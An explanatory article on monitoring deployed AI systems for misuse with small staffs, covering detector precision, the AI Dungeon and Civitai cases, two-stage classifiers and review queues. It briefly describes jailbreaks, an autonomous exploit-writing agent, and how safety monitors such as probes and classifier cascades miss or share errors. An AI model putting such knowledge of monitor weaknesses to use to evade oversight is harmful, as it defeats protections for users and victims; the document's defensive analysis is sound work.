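# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse with a small staff

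## Who watches a deployed AI system, and for what

Monitoring for misuse means noticing when people use an AI system for purposes that the law or the system's own rules forbid, and responding. It starts when the system opens to users and continues as long as the system runs. The job usually falls to the *operator*, the organisation that offers the system to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. Operators range from some of the largest companies in the world to companies with a handful of staff, like those behind AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which a language model writes the story, and Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models. The company that runs the underlying model and sells access to it is the *model provider*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers and operators, since each also offers its own chatbot.

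### How it differs from testing, refusal training and maintenance

Companies test models before release, but testers have to guess what people will try, and real use can show that they guessed wrong. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes two such mistakes from the company's first two years of selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI had built its detection around the dangers that research predicted, such as misleading political content and malware, but the hundreds of actors it went on to stop had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking.

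Training a model to refuse differs from monitoring because it works on one request at a time. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, counts it among the purely preventive methods, along with filters on what goes into a model and what comes out. Citing figures from the time of GPT-4, he reports that OpenAI had cut that model's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users found a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards) within 24 hours of its release. Monitoring also tracks each user's requests over time, which gives the operator evidence that refusals alone leave unused. If a filter keeps blocking the same user's requests, the operator can mark that user as high-risk, then send a warning, reduce access or impose a ban.

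*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, sorts the monitoring of live systems into six categories. Four of them cover whether the system does its job, whether the service stays up, how well it serves its users, and how it affects society at large. The other two are security and compliance. Misuse belongs mainly under security, and partly under compliance, which includes violations of terms of service. An engineer who watches only error rates and response times will not see misuse, because a fraudster who gets fluent translations quickly looks the same on those measures as a satisfied customer.

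### Provider, operator, business customer, end user

A request to an AI system often involves several parties. The provider sells access to the system through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The operator builds a product on the system and may sell that product to a business customer, such as a recruitment firm, whose employees or clients are the end users. Each party has different evidence of misuse and can stop different things.

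| Party | What it can normally see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and responses from every operator on its API, but not which end user sent them unless the operator passes on an identifier | Single requests, or an operator's whole access |
| Operator | Its users' accounts, payments and sessions, but nothing they do on other products | One user, one business customer, or a feature of the product |
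| Business customer | Who its employees or clients are and what work they should be doing, often without the logs | One person's access through its own account |
| End user | Their own conversation | Their own use (they can also report what they see) |

If all of a small operator's traffic reaches the provider under a single account, a provider that spots persistent abuse can block requests one by one or cut off the operator, including its innocent users. Under Anthropic's guidance for companies that build on its API, operators can choose to attach an ID to each end user's requests so that Anthropic can pinpoint violations more precisely. The IDs are hashed (scrambled so that the provider can tell users apart without learning who they are). The same guidance suggests that operators require customers to sign up for an account, and that they warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders.

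Information also moves poorly from deployers to developers. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found developers do not know how people use their models unless the companies deploying them find out about that use, through monitoring or from customers, and share what they learn. Privacy promises to business customers may prevent such sharing.

Misuse can also come through an operator's business customers, who may be abusers or victims themselves. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia, whose organisers used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer to write their advertising. In that case the business customer was an abuser. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), by contrast, reports on attackers who broke into companies' cloud systems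 and used up their paid access to language models, in some cases running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. In one of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. The account was in the victim's name, so banning it would have penalised the wrong party.

Some operators run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines instead of going through a provider. As Clifford points out, nobody can reliably oversee how people use such a model after its release. If the operator does not monitor the product, probably no one does.

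### What people misuse AI systems for

A model needs little beyond fluent writing to be useful for fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to targets and produce images of forged documents. The scammers' own messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Although OpenAI has its own investigators, it needed a lead from WhatsApp to begin this investigation.

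The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British body that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, found more AI-generated images of such abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and a little over 4,500. These counts don't show which products made the images, but the product is known in one prominent case. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users generate sexually explicit images of women and minors. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and xAI announced new restrictions.

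The current example of a cyberattack involves an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) described attackers' move from simple prompting to autonomous systems built from several agents. Help Net Security describes one, exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, then writes and launches an attack on that flaw, with no person involved. Its owner had connected it to several companies' models as well as local ones, so any one provider would have seen only part of the traffic.

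Anthropic has published cases of its model, Claude, being used for surveillance and weapons work. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used it to engineer a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. A cell in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets, though many but not all of its requests were blocked. Anthropic presents its published cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse, so a small operator should not read them as a sample of its own traffic.

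These kinds of misuse also differ in how much a reviewer needs to see to recognize them. Abuse imagery can be identified from the output alone. A translated love letter looks harmless by itself, and a reviewer can tell that it is part of a scam only by knowing who is sending it, to how many people, and what the sender asks for next.

### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring runs in a loop of five steps: record, detect, review, respond, and check what the first four missed. Suppose the operator of a writing assistant forbids fraud. It records prompts and responses together with the account and the time. A *detector*, meaning any automated component that marks a message, session or account as possible misuse, flags a request for a text telling a stranger to pay a fee before collecting a prize. A member of staff reads the flagged message and the conversation around it, then decides whether it is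 misuse, since the user could be a swindler, a novelist, or a bank employee preparing a course on scams. If the user is a swindler, the operator suspends the account, and may also look for linked accounts or tell the provider or the police. Later, someone reads a sample of unflagged conversations and goes through outside complaints to find swindlers the detector missed. What they find leads the operator to change the detector and sometimes what gets recorded.

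Misuse can be detected as it happens or by reviewing traffic afterwards. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 lists real-time classifiers separately from offline monitoring. Real-time classifiers can stop a response before the user sees it, while offline monitoring allows time to look at more than one exchange.

A weak step undermines the steps after it. A reviewer sees only one message with no context if there are no records, and can't examine any flag properly if there are too many. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a rough picture of the whole process working. The company found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators, analysed how their owners behaved, and updated its detectors to look for that behaviour. The figure of 832 includes only the accounts it caught, and the number it missed is harder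 to determine.

### The words for measuring a detector

A *flag* is one alert from a detector. The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is misuse, detected or not. *Recall* is the share of misuse that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent traffic that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be misuse.

People often confuse a detector's false-positive rate, the share of innocent traffic it flags, with its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. An operator who confuses them can buy a detector truthfully advertised as having a low false-positive rate and then find that most of its flags are wrong. This happens when misuse is so rare that even a tiny share of innocent traffic outnumbers all the misuse.

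The quantities also differ in how easily an operator can measure them. Measuring precision takes almost no extra work, since reviewers already judge flags and only have to keep count. Recall and the base rate are harder to measure because they depend on misuse that nobody flagged, which an operator finds only by looking for it. Another quantity is *review capacity*, the number of flags that the available staff can judge properly in a day. Staff have to rush or delay any flags beyond that number.

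### What NIST found about staffing

How well organisations manage all this is poorly documented. Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked practitioners about it in three workshops in April and May 2025: two small ones, one for federal specialists and one for outside experts, and a large one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in total. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

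Several attendees said the cost of comprehensive monitoring was a barrier, and some said that organisations may skip monitoring because of it. Keeping a person in the loop adds to the cost, as do long tasks carried out by agents. One attendee said customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring unless someone first persuades them of its value. Attendees also described difficulty recruiting qualified people and training existing staff, and one warned that an organisation short of experts ends up with "blind spots and overconfidence." Overconfidence seems the worse danger for a small team, since an absence of alerts can mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody knew what to look for.

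The method is limited because it collects difficulties without measuring how common they are, and it provides no headcounts, budgets or numbers of flags per reviewer. More than half of those at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers, while roughly a quarter came from companies that deploy or distribute AI systems. Misuse by users also gets rather little attention. The only barrier listed specifically under security is detecting models that behave deceptively, which is a different problem from detecting deceptive users. On compliance, however, attendees said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their terms of service, and gave child sexual abuse material as an example.

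The workshops raised mostly questions about what should follow a detection. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected." Another asked who can act on a finding, and the authors leave open who should do the monitoring. The literature offered little help, since developers publish hardly anything about how they respond to violations or whether users can appeal. A small operator therefore has few models to copy and will have to write its own plan before the first serious flag arrives.

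## Two small operators: AI Dungeon and Civitai

Latitude, the Utah start-up behind AI Dungeon, and Civitai, the image-model site, each had about twenty employees when their survival came to depend on monitoring users. Latitude had to build a filter quickly in 2021 because it risked losing its only model provider. Civitai already had a working system and rebuilt it in 2025 while payment companies were deciding whether to keep serving the site. Both companies have published accounts of what they did, and journalists and researchers have investigated many of the same events.

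### AI Dungeon: a filter built in a hurry

AI Dungeon launched in December 2019 with an open-source model from OpenAI and drew 100,000 players in its first month. It moved to the much stronger GPT-3 in July 2020. By spring 2021 it had more than 20,000 players a day, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* put the staff of Latitude, the game's developer, at 20. There were therefore about a thousand daily players for every employee, and most employees presumably had work other than monitoring.

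Players had complained within days of the launch that the model brought up sex unprompted, and in the first months some had noticed that it occasionally wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that dropped suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotica, because the model used euphemisms instead. Staff also banned players they learned had generated sexual content about children. OpenAI required most customers to run OpenAI's filters, but it had exempted Latitude.

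OpenAI and Latitude disagree about who first raised the problem in 2021. OpenAI told Wired that it had used a new monitoring system to find players typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children, and that it then asked Latitude to act at once. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it learned players were publishing such stories and took the matter to OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI described what players typed and Latitude described what they published. Either way, OpenAI required Latitude to build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut it down, and chose to build its own filter.

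The filter went live without notice to players. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop." It flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player swore, and it stopped a player whose character was a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Players also posted examples of stories it should have caught but missed.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the first filter as a blocklist, meaning a list of forbidden terms. A blocklist was poorly suited to detecting sexual content about children, because sexual content and children were each common and permitted separately. Latitude allowed erotica about adults, and one player who analysed 188,000 adventures that he had obtained through a security flaw found sexually explicit words in 31% of them. Children also appear innocently in many kinds of stories.

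The first version could also ban players automatically. Some lost their accounts over innocent stories, and others over text they had not written. Players discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene by itself, and the filter would attribute it to the player. To avoid this, an operator has to record which text came from the user and which from the model, and check that record before punishing anyone.

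Then players learned that Latitude's staff might read their private stories. The company explained that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but might go through the player's other stories if it looked right. Its chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that a Latitude developer did the reviewing, and only in very few cases. This is quite a reasonable reviewing procedure, but players had treated the game as private, and some used it for things they would tell nobody. One was working through their own experience of child sexual assault. News of the security flaw, which had exposed every story in the game, came out at about the same time.

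On 27 May 2021, Latitude found out that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a single contractor at Taskup, a company Latitude had never hired. OpenAI's data-labelling vendor was using Taskup to label text to improve OpenAI's detection of sexual content about children. Some of that text came from AI Dungeon, without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player. Latitude delayed telling its players, partly on its lawyers' advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve Latitude's public statements.

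In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and agreed with OpenAI that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Techdirt notes that responses to those requests were slower. But players were wrongly flagged and suspended less often, and OpenAI's model no longer answered requests that broke OpenAI's rules.

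Latitude has since changed its main provider and no longer depends on a single one. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude never moderates unpublished single-player stories, and it does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for what they do in them. The limits apply to the model, which should not produce content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The system generates several continuations and shows the player one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened, and no person reviews the case. Published stories must follow community guidelines. An automatic check gives each scenario an age rating before publication, and the author can ask a person to reconsider the rating.

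This is a defensible choice for a game with a small staff, because when the filter makes a mistake, the player now loses only one continuation and the company spends no time on review. But Latitude also gives up a lot, since it has promised not to act even against a player who keeps trying to get around the limits. An operator whose product could help with fraud or hacking would find it much harder to make that promise.

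### Civitai: nine people and 600 million images

Civitai, founded in 2022, runs many of its users' models on its own machines. Much of what users share consists of LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that let an existing model produce a new style, character or person. In late 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that users were generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography," according to material in leaked Slack chats. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that, as a result, OctoML, which had supplied Civitai with computing services, ended the relationship and Civitai added new blocks within days. Civitai's founder told VentureBeat, in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, that half the team worked on content moderation.

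According to Civitai's transparency report for 2024, the company had 22 staff that December. About 40% of them, or roughly nine people, handled moderation, community and content creation.

| Civitai in 2024 | Whole year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos generated on the site | 599.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Images published | 39.9 million | 109,000 |
| Reports from users | 586,800 | 1,600 |
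| Reports that led to action | 338,500 | 925 |
| Images removed | 730,000 | 2,000 |
| Users banned (including bots) | 17,500 | 48 |

Even if all nine had worked every day and handled only user reports, each would have had to handle nearly 180 a day. Civitai removed more than twice as many images as there were reports that led to action, so automated detection probably accounted for a large part of the removals.

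*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report from the child-safety organisation Thorn, gives further figures, which Civitai supplied and Thorn did not audit. Over roughly a year to April 2025, Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its child-safety rules and showed users almost 1.7 million warnings. It confirmed 191 generated images as abuse material and reported them to the US clearing house for such cases. Civitai also stated that a person reviews every prompt and image its filters flag. If all 338,292 prompts reached a reviewer, they would add more than 900 items a day to the user reports, and each of the nine people would have under two minutes per item in an eight-hour day. Contractors outside the 22 may have helped, but if they did not, many of the reviews must have been very brief.

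Civitai put the accuracy of its in-house image detectors at 75% to 80%. At 80%, they would mislabel 320,000 of the 1.6 million images generated each day, too many for people to check. Either some further step must narrow these down before review, or the accuracy figure must come from a test set much harder than ordinary traffic. According to Thorn, Civitai reported in October 2024 that it had made no progress on its commitments since July, citing other work priorities. In April 2025 it was still not testing newly uploaded models for their ability to produce abuse material before hosting them.

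### From 18,000 rules to written policies

At the start of 2025, Civitai detected misuse with hand-written text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and with OpenAI's moderation service for prompts. According to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), each new way around the rules required someone to file a ticket, a developer to write a patch, and a colleague to review it before release. This took days, and the abuse continued until the patch was released.

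In March 2025 Civitai began scanning generated images with a model that can interpret both pictures and text. It also began using a tool from Moonbounce that lets policy staff write a structured rule, test it on hundreds of images, check its errors and deploy it without a developer. When payment companies demanded that Civitai prohibit several new categories of content that April, the change took hours instead of the weeks of engineering the old system would have needed.

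Civitai brought in volunteers in May 2025 through a game called Knights of New Order, in which users help rate how explicit images are. Civitai reports millions of ratings a month. These ratings correct individual labels and give the company human judgments to check its detectors against, in numbers a team of nine could never produce. Civitai has not published how often the volunteers agree with each other or with its staff. The task is fairly safe to give to volunteers, since a mistake puts an image in the wrong category and doesn't cause anyone to lose an account.

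### Losing card payments, and getting them back

The new April categories covered incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis, and guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed them to pressure from payment processors, which handle websites' card transactions. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from images of real individuals and made those images harder to find.

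The new rules did not save Civitai's card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that they would stop on 23 May 2025, after which users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships by card. Civitai told users that the processors had found the site "still outside their comfort zone." Users asked why it did not reverse the rules, since they had failed. The company replied that specialist payment firms would not open talks without the rules in place.

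Those firms wanted more, and Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced that all models and images depicting real people, even innocent ones, would be removed. Staff had until the end of that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributed the ban to payment pressure, new legislation and 404 Media's own reporting. Two months later, Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) told users that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's generator.

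Card payments returned in October 2025, through the processor Stripe, on a separate site called Civitai Green. That site is for safe-for-work material, while adult content stays on the original site under a different currency (Civitai, 2025). Civitai credits its monitoring for the return of card payments, because partners could see how much control it had over content and how fast it could adapt. The monitoring may well have helped, but Stripe's acceptance of a site without pornography doesn't necessarily mean it was persuaded by how Civitai monitors pornography.

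### What outsiders found on the site

The best independent evidence on Civitai's enforcement concerns its bounties, which are users' offers to pay for a model or image they want. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. A language model sorted the requests by theme, and a person checked every one that seemed to ask for a deepfake, meaning an image of a real, identifiable individual. The check confirmed 323 deepfake requests, of which 290 targeted women.

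Civitai banned sexual images of real people throughout that period, yet 24 of the requests were for explicit material. These requests were on public pages that listed a price, and three researchers found them. The site was supposed to show a notice on requests involving real people, reminding users of the rules and offering the person depicted a way to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but 58.3% of the explicit ones, though the second figure is based on only 24 requests, about ten of which lacked the notice.

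Ghosh and colleagues also report a result in Civitai's favor. When they ran the same bounties through OpenAI's moderation service, Civitai's own ratings were stricter. They also found that the most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties. This is useful to a short-staffed team because reviewing a few busy accounts takes much less time than reviewing everything.

The paper's data end before the image scanning, the new policy tool and the ban on real people, so the percentages don't show whether the rebuilt system works better. The paper adds that both explicit and non-explicit deepfakes still seemed to be on the site at the time of writing. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* likewise relayed a finding by MIT Technology Review, in early 2026, that deepfake requests and responses were still available. Neither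 source gives a count, so the ban may have removed most of the material or little of it.

Even thorough removal of a model has limits, because people can copy the file. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports 23,947 image models openly advertised for harmful services across eight model-sharing sites, including 10,678 on Civitai. The count includes anything that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, so many of those models were within Civitai's own rules. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large number of its models appeared on CivArchive, an index of models hosted elsewhere that publishes no content policy. Wang, Xu and Lin found 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through CivArchive. Removal does stop people running a model on Civitai's machines, which helps because not everyone has the hardware or skill to run it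 at home.

### Haste, privacy and outside pressure

Both companies had to change their rules at short notice, so a tight deadline alone doesn't explain why Latitude fared so much worse. Latitude tested its filter on live players and let it ban them, whereas Civitai's staff could test a rule on stored images first. A similar test on a few hundred ordinary stories would probably have exposed the laptop problem in an afternoon. Such a small test can miss rarer faults, however. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 innocent images, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% (by the usual rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size). Across the 109,000 images published on Civitai each day, nearly all of them innocent, that rate would produce about a thousand wrong flags. A new rule should therefore start by flagging or hiding content, which staff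 can undo, and ban people only once its record on real traffic is known.

Civitai's use of volunteers also depends on its images already being public. Latitude could hardly have asked players to rate each other's private stories. Latitude's promises about its own reviewers did not cover OpenAI's contractors, so before an operator tells users who may read their text, it has to ask its provider who else may read it.

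How quickly each company could correct a mistake depended a good deal on who had to agree. Latitude's players waited from spring until mid-August for relief from the filter, and the fix needed OpenAI's consent. Civitai could rewrite a rule by itself in hours, but the deepfakes that remained after the ban suggest that applying a rule to everything already on the site took longer.

Outside pressure clearly moved both companies. In the autumn of 2024, Civitai had no time to work on its child-safety commitments, but six months later, with its income at stake, it began enforcing several new categories within hours. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. A small operator can reduce its exposure to such pressure by using more than one provider, as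 Latitude did, but it can't do without payment companies.

404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that payment companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, though it accepts that some of the models they pushed off Civitai were doing real harm. The order of Civitai's bans gives the complaint some support, since Civitai banned images of hypnosis and diapers in April 2025, a month before it banned models built to imitate real people. An operator that lets its payment company set its priorities may spend scarce review time on content that embarrasses the payment company before dealing with the users who do the most damage.

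## Working out how many flags a small team can review

Civitai's reviewers may have had under two minutes for each flag. Before switching on a detector, an operator can calculate the daily workload from a few numbers and see whether its own staff would have as little time.

### Precision when misuse is rare

Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be misuse, depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate:

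precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is flagged misuse as a share of all traffic. The denominator is that share plus flagged innocent traffic, also as a share of all traffic.

This example uses invented figures. An operator handles 50,000 conversations a day, of which 1 in 5,000, or 10, are misuse. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so the detector flags 9 of the 10, plus about 500 of the 49,990 innocent conversations. That makes 509 flags a day, with a precision of 1.8%. At five minutes each, they take 42 hours to review.

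Suppose the operator has one reviewer, who spends six hours a day judging flags. This is realistic for a full-time job, since Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) observed in *QUEST* that Facebook moderators' productive hours often fall short of their hours at work. The reviewer can judge 72 flags a day. If 9 of those are real, at most 63 can be false, so the false-positive rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.13% with no loss of recall.

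The base rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but it hardly affects the workload. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy before other safeguards apply, so about 1 in 2,100 would not. That figure counts outputs that break one policy, which isn't quite the same as misuse by users. At that rate, the operator would have 23 cases a day instead of 10, and the detector would produce 521 flags instead of 509. If misuse were ten times rarer than in the example, there would still be about 500 flags, and on some days none of them would be real. An operator can therefore plan its staffing from the false-positive rate alone, which it can estimate by running the detector on a few thousand ordinary conversations.

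Low precision can also make people stop paying attention to the flags they do have time for. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer network with two break-ins a day and a single security officer who has other duties. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the officer would get around 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be paying attention. He based this on studies of people running power stations and factories, which suggested that most lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

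A full-time flag reviewer probably tolerates more false flags than an officer who has to stop other work for each alarm. But the illustrative detector has about the same precision as Axelsson's 100-alarm case. For half its flags to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,500.

### Adding a second detector

The operator could make its detector stricter, but it would lose correct flags along with the false ones. The usual alternative is two-stage filtering, in which a second detector checks only the conversations the first has flagged. Because these are about 1% of the traffic, the second detector can be slower and more expensive per conversation.

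Suppose the second detector keeps 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones. About 8 real flags and 50 false ones remain, so the reviewer gets 58 flags and needs a little under five hours. Recall drops to 81%, because the second detector discards a tenth of the misuse that the first one caught.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how such a system performed on a month of real traffic to one of Anthropic's models. A *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes and takes very little computing, checked all the traffic and passed about 5.5% to a separate language model trained to spot the forbidden material. Together they flagged 0.05% of the traffic. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as using an earlier, larger detector on everything. The probe could be set to flag more than necessary because its false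 alarms only used some extra computing, while a false alarm by the whole system meant refusing a user's request.

At 50,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean 25 flags, which one reviewer could handle. But Anthropic's system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator with ten such systems for ten kinds of misuse could get 250 flags a day, more than three times the 72 its reviewer can judge across all of them.

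The illustrative figure of 58 flags assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, meaning that the second detector is no more likely to flag an innocent conversation if the first has flagged it. This is often untrue, because the innocent conversations that one detector flags tend to be unusual, such as a novelist's dialogue for a con man, and another detector may well flag them too. If the second detector flags every innocent conversation that the first one does, all 500 false flags remain, even though the second flags only 10% of innocent traffic overall.

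| Illustrative set-up | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, false-positive rate 1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| One detector, false-positive rate 0.126% | 9 | 63 | 12.5% | 6 hours |
| Two detectors, independent errors | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 4.8 hours |
| Two detectors, same false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% | 42 hours |

Overlap in what the detectors miss has the opposite effect. If both detectors miss the same one case in ten, the second loses no more cases and recall stays at 90%. Overlapping false alarms are therefore the main danger for a team short of review time.

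Some evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to detectors that answer only yes or no, because two such detectors that are both wrong must give the same answer. The paper's test of 20 models rating how well résumés fitted jobs is a closer comparison, and there too the models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated. Buying the second detector from another vendor may therefore help less than an operator would expect.

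*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a related problem in judging pairs of answers against written criteria. A cheap judge decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger judge. The cheap judge's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well on most of the test sets, but its most confident errors were also the ones other judges most often repeated. The combination was therefore little more accurate than the stronger judge alone. This matters less in monitoring, where the second stage exists mainly to save work.

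Detectors that work in different ways seem to overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a language-model detector's scores than two language-model detectors' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with one such detector also stopped more attacks than pairing two of them. Only someone who runs the model can build a probe, so an operator that buys access through an API cannot use this method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stages with different tasks. A fast first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one assesses whether the response is dangerous. OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals on biological topics separately from its detectors, so that the two are less likely to fail at the same time.

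An operator can test the assumption with little effort by running a proposed second detector on 300 flags that reviewers have already rejected. If the detector keeps about 30 of them, the 10% figure holds. The operator can't check the figure with a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which also pairs a probe that takes little compute with a language model, measures false positives separately on random traffic and on "hard negatives", innocent examples chosen because they resemble misuse.

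### How long flags wait

A reviewer who has enough hours in total can still fall behind, because flags arrive unevenly. The simplest model of this is a queue with one server, in which flags arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average. The average wait before a review begins is then:

wait = (arrivals ÷ capacity) ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With 58 flags a day and a capacity of 72, the wait is 0.058 of a six-hour working day, or 21 minutes. With 70 flags a day, it is almost three hours. About a fifth more flags make the wait more than eight times as long because a reviewer who is busy 97% of the time has almost no spare time to catch up after a burst of flags. Changing the model's assumptions changes the exact numbers but not the steep rise near capacity. For example, if every review took exactly five minutes, both waits would be half as long.

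Facebook found the same pattern with QUEST, its simulator of human review. In one planning example, Makhijani and colleagues tested moving an extra queue of work to the company's reviewers in Texas. The move would have raised the share of time those reviewers spent busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to finish a job from 189 seconds to 1,343. Facebook's reviewers at 96.4% still finished jobs in about three minutes, whereas a lone reviewer at 97% leaves flags waiting for hours, because in a large pool someone is usually about to become available. A small team therefore needs to keep a larger share of its time free than a large one does.

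Nights and weekends make waits much longer than the formula's estimate, which covers only flags that arrive while the reviewer is working. If the 58 flags arrive evenly around the clock, about 43 come in during the 18 hours when nobody is reviewing. The reviewer starts the day with more than three and a half hours of backlog, and flags that arrived overnight wait about 11 hours on average before the reviewer reads them.

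Weekends turn this delay into a shortage of review time. The system produces 406 flags in seven days, but a reviewer working five days can judge 360. The backlog grows by 46 flags a week, and on the first Monday morning about 160 are waiting, more than two days' work. To keep up, the operator has to hold flags below 51 a day or pay for a few hours of weekend review. It also needs spare capacity to cover holidays, illness and reviewers' other work, such as answering appeals.

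Makhijani and colleagues used simulation because the textbook formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, which Facebook didn't have. A small operator can do something similar in a spreadsheet, using the times of last month's flags and the reviewer's actual shifts to calculate how long each flag would have waited. For misuse that can do serious harm within hours, these waits may show that the system has to block or pause the activity automatically until someone can look at it.

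### Setting the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a conversation becomes a flag. Suppose the score is a well-calibrated probability, so that one in five conversations scoring 20% really is misuse. Call that probability p. Flagging the conversation costs something if it is innocent, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

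p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a false alarm that takes five minutes costs $2.50. For a scam that would cost its victims $500, the threshold for reviewing a flag is a 0.5% chance that it is right, so the operator should accept flags that are almost certainly wrong. For spam that does $10 of harm, the threshold is 20%. If a flag also blocks the user automatically, a false alarm harms an innocent customer as well, so the threshold rises.

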